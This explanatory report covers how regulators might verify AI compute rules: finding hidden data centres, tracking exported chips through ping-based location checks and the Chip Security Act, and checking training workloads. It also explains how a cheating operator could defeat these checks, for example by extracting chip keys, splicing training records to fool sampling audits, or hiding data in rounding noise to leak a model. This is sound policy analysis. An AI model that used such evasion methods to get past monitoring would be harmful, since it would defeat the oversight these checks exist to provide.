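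### Permits, purchases and people

Permits often reveal a data centre before there is anything to photograph. In the United States, an operator normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate a site's planned power capacity, since backup generators often match peak demand. These estimates are less reliable when operators install less backup, as they increasingly do at the largest AI sites, or change their plans after filing. Many governments do not put permits online, and a government that wanted to hide a data centre would be unlikely to publish its permits.

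Sales records show who bought AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The number of missing chips is an upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, but a very loose one. Knowing who owns the chips also does not reveal where they are, which is why some proposals would track each chip from the factory.

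Large clusters cost enough to leave a financial trail. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, the cluster of 100,000 chips would cost about $5.3 billion, and the cluster of 1,000 about $53 million. Intelligence agencies could look for payments of this size. They could also look for purchases of the equipment that data centres need, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes.

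People who work on a secret project may also reveal it. Developers named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels and financial rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

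A single informant can reveal a data centre that looks ordinary from above, but nobody knows how reliable this method would be. A government can choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and such teams may get smaller as AI does more of the engineering.

### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that observers can reliably detect a data centre of about 10 megawatts or more, roughly 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody is trying to hide it. At that size an operator would normally use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building needs only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, so one beside such a small building looks odd. Smaller clusters can use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets.

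The table shows how the signs weaken as a cluster shrinks. It assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 20% overhead, as before, and the chip speed from the earlier example of a training run. The last column gives the time each cluster would need to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Chips | Power | What is visible outside | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 168 MW | Extensive cooling equipment and a substation | 3 days |
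| 10,000 | 17 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the size of building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1.7 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Over 9 months |
| 100 | 0.17 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

A cluster near the limit of detection could therefore exceed the EU threshold in about a month, and one that looks like a hotel could within a year. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach the former US threshold. Outside observation is much better suited to enforcing a limit on the very largest training runs than a limit at the EU's level.

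Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from only one analysis, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below it. But recognising a data centre in an image is easier than searching a whole country for one, the task that worried the Federation of American Scientists. A search would also find many data centres that aren't used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts, and that non-AI work accounted for over 80% of data-centre power.

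The limit also depends on the chips. In November 2026 Huawei's Horinger site had about 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), only 7% of its computing capacity. Horinger therefore needs more than two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing, so a secret cluster of Huawei chips would be easier to find than an equally capable one using the best American chips. As chips improve, clusters need less power for the same computing and become harder to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could do over two and a half times as much computing after two years.

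A government can make a site even harder to find, for instance by disguising the building or supplying its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can then rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues point out that hiding a data centre costs more than building one openly and involves more people, any of whom might talk. They treat satellite images as a supplement to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, because a determined state could evade satellite detection.

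Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. They estimate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a state could probably hide many such clusters and train one model across them. Their argument is strongest for chips not yet made, because chips already in use would still have to be found.

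### Knowing who uses a building and why

Even a complete map of the world's data centres would leave out much of what a regulator needs, such as who owns and uses the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 221 megawatts of IT power, but says only that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. The same doubt applies to many American sites, because AI companies often rent computing from other firms under secret contracts. To apply the US rule of November 2026 to a data centre in Johor, regulators would need to know who its customers are, which pictures of the building cannot show.

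Estimates for known sites also change. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that on one day in November 2026, analysts lowered their estimates for Horinger from 184 to 170 megawatts and from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Such revisions matter little for tracking national investment, but they could determine whether a site is above or below a legal limit.

It is harder to observe what a site computes than who owns it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider outside observation useful for learning in broad terms how another country is investing in computing and power, but of limited use for checking rules about computation. A building used to train a new model can have the same kind of cooling equipment and substation as one used to run a finished model for customers.

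People with inside knowledge can sometimes supply details that satellite images can't. In September 2026 TechNode (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, described a data centre that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was building in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plans said it would contain at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. They also said that DeepSeek intended to use the chips for inference and had no current plans to train models on them. Satellite images could later confirm that the data centre was built and roughly how much power it can use, but the building might look the same if DeepSeek decided to train models there.

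## Tracking AI chips after they are exported

A server holding eight AI chips fits on a pallet, so satellites cannot follow it from a warehouse in Malaysia to a data centre in China. The United States can still influence where it ends up, because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and the factories that make them depend on American technology. Since 2022 the US government has used this position to decide who abroad may have the chips, and Congress is now close to requiring companies to check where the chips go after they are sold.

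### How US law follows a chip

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain places or customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the American licences for AI chips. A rule that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss most of these chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and they often go straight to server makers elsewhere in Asia.

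The *foreign direct product rule* applies US export law to certain foreign-made goods if their makers used particular American technology or software, or factory equipment derived from it. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so a chip can be subject to US law even if it has never been in the United States. In 2020 the US government extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company.

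US law also continues to apply after the first sale. A Malaysian company that lawfully imports Nvidia servers needs a new licence to send them on to China, and it may need one to transfer them to another company in Malaysia. American officials cannot search the company's warehouse, but they can stop it from buying more American technology and prosecute anyone involved in a violation who comes within reach of a US court.

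Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse applications to sell chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. That month it began to review them case by case. Licences require, among other conditions, that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips and that a company ship to China no more than half the volume it sells to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 sales would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term but would not slow China's efforts to replace American chips.

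The Chinese government also affects where exported chips go. According to Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

### How many chips smugglers move

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined chip smuggling and ways to detect it in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Feldgoise, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. If they were all in one place, they would need about 750 megawatts, based on the assumptions used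 earlier for a cluster of 100,000 chips, and the site would be easy to see from space.

The estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. For example, if the known schemes had moved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 with half of all smuggled chips undetected and 500,000 with 90% undetected.

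In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a common smuggling route. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced likely routes using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, and found that Chinese universities were among the buyers. Smugglers also supply other countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a deal, first reported by Bloomberg, that sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

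In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smuggling was taking place.

BIS looks for smuggling through trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and occasional checks on customers abroad. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) noted, citing Reuters. These devices help only with shipments that officials already suspect, while a check built into the chips could cover all of them.

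### Measuring distance with a signal

The leading proposal is *delay-based location verification*, also known as ping-based verification. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, and it works in four steps:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
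3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot prepare an answer in advance.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the distance *d* must satisfy

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels about 300,000 km a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds between a server and a chip puts the chip within 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer against someone determined to cheat, because radio links are faster than fibre.

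If the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Johor, just across the strait, a reply within 10 milliseconds is too fast to have come from Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away, or from the Chinese mainland. The test has to be much stricter if the chip is supposed to be in Hanoi, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. A server in Hanoi would need a reply in less than about 0.9 milliseconds, which leaves little time for the chip to sign the number or for the network to carry it.

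A chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow one could come from a smuggled chip or a congested network, so it justifies little beyond further investigation. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that timing replies is much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and still precise enough to help enforce export controls. GPS also works badly inside data centres because its signals are too weak to get through the walls.

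The test locates a chip's key, not the chip itself. If smugglers can extract the key, they can use a computer in Malaysia to respond to the test while the chip is used in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware instead. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but the method could still fail with hundreds of thousands of chips, or if someone tries to imitate a chip's peculiarities.

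A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The regulator then sees only that the chip has stopped responding, as it would if it had broken. If a thousand chips from one buyer stop responding in the same week, officials have good reason to question the buyer, but they still don't know where the chips are.

Knowing a chip's location also doesn't establish who is using it or what it computes, which requires other techniques. This is a serious limitation for the American rule of November 2026, because chips that a Chinese company rents in Johor are where they are supposed to be and can pass every location check.

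### How the alternatives compare

The CSET researchers compared delay-based verification with physical inspections, video inspections, inspections of chips mailed in by their owners, inventory software, and other ways of locating chips electronically. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some had further weaknesses.

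The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many smuggled chips each of the two methods could be expected to find per dollar. Physical inspections did not find more in any scenario. Because the scenarios cover so many combinations of conditions, this result is stronger than one based on a single set of assumptions, but it still comes from a model, and nobody has yet run either method on a large scale. The researchers would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

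The equipment looks cheap. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, roughly the value of 70 to 330 smuggled chips at the price per chip in the Russian deal. These estimates exclude the cost of investigators to follow up the alerts, and BIS already has too few investigators.

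Accuracy is a bigger problem. CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. A signal in fibre covers 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so an unexplained delay of that length adds about 20 miles to the estimated distance. The method can show that a chip is still in the right part of the world, but it could miss a smuggler moving the chip across town to a different company.

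Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a version in the House. The bill would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The original bill allowed 180 days to implement this, but the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year.

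In June Huizenga offered the Act as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule. The rule would require every AI data-centre chip that a company exported or moved between foreign owners to have a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether the chip had gone to a forbidden destination. Delay-based verification would qualify, as would periodic audits at the customer's site or regular confirmation from a trusted company, usually American, that it still controlled all its chips. Officials could also keep a register of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad.

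The amendment does not allow the department to use the Act to require physical changes to the hardware or a *kill switch*, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely. It also exempts chips inside the United States.

Some critics think these requirements are too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random. A data centre owner who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips to fill empty racks or move incriminating equipment out. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason. The Commerce Department could address this by requiring surprise visits when it writes the detailed rules.

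The Act gained support after lawmakers began to examine Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US prosecutors accuse of helping to divert Nvidia's products to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. On 3 December 2026, the day Huang testified, Senator Tim Scott agreed to include the Act in the defence bill. He was the last committee chairman whose approval its supporters needed.

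The final text of the defence bill came out on 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the defence bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. That would give the November rule on foreign data centres a firmer legal basis.

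The House could vote within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so the Act will probably become law. Under the June timetable, tracking would then become compulsory around the end of 2027. By then, the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 would be at least two years old, and the Act would do little to find them.

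### Can chipmakers do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, has opposed the Act since 2025. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia's engineers apparently thought chip tracking was feasible, despite an industry group's doubts. Foster, who trained as a physicist, said the company's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. The quotation comes from an MIT Technology Review interview, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put that view in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster sponsors the Act and therefore has an interest in showing that it would work.

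Nvidia's own conduct is evidence that tracking chips is feasible. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the software to verify where their chips were. The software assesses location partly by measuring communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

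A weaker version of the industry's objection still holds, because nobody has shown that the technology works at scale against people trying to defeat it. Voltgrid News reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and that the number is growing, but Nvidia has not said how many chips it has sold in total, so the share covered is unknown. The software relies on signed reports that only Nvidia's newest generations of chips support, and the company has given no date for the new requirement.

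Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one. This is right, but it is only a reason not to rely on location alone. Knowing that 5,000 chips have left Singapore would still help an investigator who doesn't know who was renting them.

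### Trust in American chips

Foreign buyers may worry more about what the United States could do with tracking than about whether it works. In 2025, after Cotton introduced the bill, Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that the chips had no kill switches or backdoors. If other governments come to see American chips as surveillance equipment, they may buy from Huawei instead, and Washington would lose its influence over those buyers.

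Supporters answer that delay-based verification reveals only a rough location and none of the data on the chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points to the ban on requiring kill switches. The group, which campaigns for AI safety legislation, also argues that tracking would allow more exports. If officials cannot tell which chips a buyer has diverted, they must choose between refusing sales to whole regions and accepting a lot of smuggling. With tracking, they could approve a sale in Malaysia and check later whether the chips were still there.

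That argument is persuasive for a country that wants American chips and has nothing to hide, but the promise about kill switches may not last. The June text lets officials demand stronger security mechanisms after a further review. Foster also told MIT Technology Review that he planned to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect and operate. A foreign government deciding whether to build its hospitals' or army's AI on American chips has good reason to consider what a later Congress might require.

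### One country's rules

Chip tracking could give a regulator knowledge of machines abroad that it has never had before. That would extend governance beyond borders, but as American power rather than international oversight. The June text would let US officials keep a register of chips in Malaysia while exempting chips in the United States, and it gives Malaysia no vote on the rules and no right to see the register. Officials could waive the requirements if they found, among other things, that tracking unduly burdened American competitiveness.

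A single government can also change its policy. In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the publication Transformer that location verification made sense only while Washington wanted to restrict China's access to chips, and that this might not last. Within months BIS had opened the way for H200 sales, and before the end of 2026 Congress was preparing to ban Blackwell sales. A company building a data centre in Johor has to plan for several years of such changes.

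The United States cannot control the supply chain without help, either. Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines that chip factories need, so American restrictions work best when those companies' governments adopt similar ones, which forces Washington to bargain. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the version of the MATCH Act in the final defence bill was softer than the original. *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo, reports that the bill exempts Samsung's and SK's existing Chinese factories from its new equipment controls.

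The same technology could support an international agreement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that reliable location reports could help countries cooperate to keep advanced chips away from terrorist groups and rogue states. Location checks would work equally well if several governments ran the landmark servers and shared the register. Those governments would have to agree on which destinations to forbid and what to do when chips disappeared, and the United States would have to accept checks on its own chips.

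Even a shared system would cover only the chips whose makers took part. DeepSeek plans to fill its data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 chips from Huawei. Nobody would be able to locate those chips through American licences or location checks.

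## Checking what chips compute without exposing secrets

Satellite images and location checks cannot show whether chips are answering customers' questions or training a model that exceeds a legal limit, because both jobs consist of the same basic arithmetic. *Workload verification* means checking what computation a chip has performed. The most obvious method is to let an inspector read the code, the training data and the model itself, but these are an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a government that uses AI for intelligence or weapons would guard them even more closely. The openness that shows a state is keeping an agreement may also make that state less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the *transparency-security trade-off*.

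Researchers therefore look for ways to answer one narrow question, such as whether any training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, without revealing anything else. Baker and colleagues break the task into four claims that a verifier has to confirm: the operator's account of its work is true, the work complies with the rule, the declared chips did nothing else, and the operator has no undeclared chips elsewhere.

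A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. If the verifier would catch a false account 95% of the time but unreported work only 40% of the time, a sensible cheater would leave the forbidden run out and report everything else honestly, facing a 40% chance of detection.

### Usage logs and recomputation

Cloud companies already record who used which chips and for how long, because they charge for it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they use these records to report each customer's total computing to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. The calculation is

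compute = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 5,000 chips from one cloud company for 30 days, with the chip speed and 40% utilisation assumed in earlier examples. The total is about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half the EU threshold. If the customer rents the same amount from a second company, it can exceed the threshold without either company noticing, so the proposal would probably need a way for cloud companies to share information.

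These reports reveal almost nothing about a customer's model, but they show only how much computing it used, and they depend on the cloud company's honesty. A stricter approach is to keep enough detail for somebody else to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart describe a method, based on work by Yonadav Shavit and others, that goes roughly as follows:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the unfinished model. It also keeps the code, data, settings and random numbers that it used between them.
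2. The operator gives the verifier a *hash* of each record, a short code calculated from the contents. The hash does not reveal the record, but the operator cannot alter the record later without changing the hash.
3. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. The operator sends those records to a data centre that both sides trust. Computers there start from the earlier checkpoint, repeat the training and compare the result with the later one.
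5. The verifier learns only whether the results match and whether the work complied with the rule.

The method uses little extra computing, because the verifier repeats only a sample of the work. Its main requirement is the trusted data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier should supply, secure and run the computers inside, while the operator controls everything that leaves the building to make sure that only the expected answer comes out. Nobody has yet built such a facility for rival states.

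### How many pieces to check

If a fraction *f* of the recorded pieces of work breaks the rule, and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the pieces break the rule, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding one. If only 0.1% do, 300 checks have a 26% chance, and the verifier needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The total number of pieces hardly matters, so a huge data centre needs about as many checks as a small one.

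A large training run would be much easier to find than these examples suggest. A run of 10^25 FLOP would make up about a tenth of what a cluster of 100,000 chips computes in a month, so thirty random checks of that month's records would have a 96% chance of including part of it.

These figures cover only recorded work on declared chips. A cheater would probably leave the forbidden run out of the log, and checking more records cannot reveal a missing one. The formula also assumes the verifier always recognises a violation. If it missed the violation in half of the bad pieces it checked, the 95% in the first example would fall to 78%.

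Some forgeries are designed to defeat sampling. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which the operator joins records from different training runs and presents them as a single run. Every piece is genuine except at the joins. If there is one false join among 10,000 pieces, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. The verifier therefore also needs a test that takes little enough computation to run on every piece, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters.

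An operator could also invent a record of training that never took place. To make this harder, Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023 requiring the operator to use the training data in a verifiably random order. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was just trained on. Both defences worked in limited experiments. But a random order can't be fixed in advance when a model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning.

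Even an honest operator's results may not repeat exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. *DiFR* (2025) offers a way to account for this when checking inference. The verifier reruns a recorded question and answer through the model the operator says it used, with the same settings and random numbers. A statistical test then checks whether the differences are small enough to be rounding errors. Larger differences suggest that the operator used another model or changed the settings.

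### Looking for unrecorded work

To find work that the operator left out of the log, a verifier can use *compute accounting*, which means comparing the total computing the chips did with the amount the logged work required. This is difficult because a chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the job. Chips also often repeat operations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP that actually took 1.5 × 10^25. A cheater could falsely claim extra computing of this kind to hide other work.

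In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, though rerunning the declared work could lower that limit to about 6% of capacity in the best case. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could reach the EU threshold in less than two months.

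Software can also try to recognise training from patterns in power use and network traffic. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this works when the operator cooperates, but nobody had systematically tested it on disguised work. Researchers have started to collect suitable data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, and a related set of recordings includes training hidden within work declared as inference.

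### Recording network traffic

Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange results, so the traffic between them is evidence of what they are computing. A *network tap* is a device that copies this traffic, which lets a verifier check whether a sample of it fits what the operator says the chips are doing.

Taps closest to the chips would reveal the most, but they would have to handle terabytes of data a second, and manufacturers would need to redesign some of their most advanced parts to accommodate the taps. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less. Even these would handle around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so they could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to use such samples to show that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared.

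*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes routing all traffic between a data centre and the outside world through a monitoring device. The device would remove ways for the operator to hide messages, such as in unused fields or the exact timing of packets. It would then hash the contents and send the verifier only the hashes. Later, the verifier could pick some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a trusted facility, where computers would repeat the work that supposedly produced it.

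The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. Splitters in the optical fibre give each side its own copy of the signal, so each can check the other's equipment. The verifier can confirm that the hashes are correct, and the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.

This would not prevent secret computing inside the building, but would make the results hard to get out. The largest remaining gap is that an operator could hide information in the AI's answers. If a verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences, an operator can use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would close the gap. This is already possible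 on identical hardware with the same software and settings, and DeepSeek has published software designed to do it for a large commercial model.

Nobody has built the complete device. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre connection carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built traffic filters that work at the higher speed, so the gap may not be a serious obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

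Limiting the traffic would be simpler than recording it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. A group could still answer text questions, because text contains little data, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model efficiently. Inspectors would need to see the cables and networking equipment but none of the code. The limits could hinder legitimate work with images or video, and they would fail if developers found ways to train models with much less communication.

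### Attestation and confidential computing

The chips can also produce evidence about their own work. *Attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about what it is running, made with a secret key stored in the chip. It is usually part of *confidential computing*, which processes data in a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot read. A verifier could use the two to test a secret model:

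1. The developer and the verifier agree on a test program and inspect its code.
2. The chip starts up using only approved system software, loads the program and signs a statement identifying it.
3. Both sides check the statement. The developer then sends its model in encrypted form, and the verifier sends its test questions.
4. The chip decrypts them in the protected area, runs the test and signs the result.

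The verifier learns the result without seeing the model, and the developer cannot prepare for the questions because it cannot see them. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

Chips could also sign a certificate for each training run, identifying the code and data that produced the model. An operator might delete a certificate that showed a violation, so Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a count of the certificates it has signed, which nobody can turn back. If the count is 500 and the operator hands over 499 certificates, the verifier knows one is missing.

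This approach needs little extra computing because the chip does the work only once. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all introduced or announced some form of confidential computing. Its weakness is security. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with a software update, but others are permanent, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

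A further problem is that rival states might have to rely on chips designed by each other's companies. An American verifier could hardly accept a signed statement from a Huawei chip without knowing that Huawei had not built in a way to forge it. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and comparing them with the published design. That would be slow and expensive, and the manufacturer would have to reveal some of its secrets.

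Engineers could also put a separate security processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. This approach is called FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". A small processor that only monitors another chip is easier to secure than a fast AI chip. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

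### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator performs a calculation on secret data and produces a mathematical proof that the result is correct. The verifier can check the proof on its own computer, and a false statement has almost no chance of passing. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, which makes the method attractive to rivals.

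The drawback is the time needed to produce the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network far smaller than a modern language model. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The paper concludes that proving the whole training of a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

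Their own system instead proves how well a finished model performs. The auditor chooses the type of test, and the developer commits to a particular version of the model, much as an operator commits to a record by hashing it. The auditor reveals the test material only after this commitment, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit it. The developer then runs the test and proves the score without revealing the model's parameters.

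Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These results are encouraging, but the times are sums for a model's main operations rather than measurements of one complete proof. The tests also used short passages of 512 tokens and models much smaller than the leading ones.

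A proof like this could show that a model passed a safety test, but not how much compute went into training it, so it would not help enforce a compute threshold. A verifier would also need other evidence that the tested model was the one the company used.

### Sending inspectors

Many of these technical problems are easier to solve if inspectors can enter the data center. They can count chips, install cameras, look for signs of tampering and confirm that an operator has disconnected a cluster from its power supply. The *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, published by their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that physical inspections could begin almost immediately with existing technology. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI, so it has an interest in showing that governments could verify one.

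Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that access can make up for immature technology. If inspectors can read the code running on the chips, nobody has to invent a secure way of analysing it. This is true, but such access gives up much of the secrecy that the other methods are meant to protect. Inspectors may also struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code the chips are running.

The two sides could limit what information inspectors take home. Inspectors could live on site and have little contact with their own country, or report only a yes or no. An AI system could do some of the inspecting, and the two sides could wipe its memory afterwards, as long as both trusted it in the first place.

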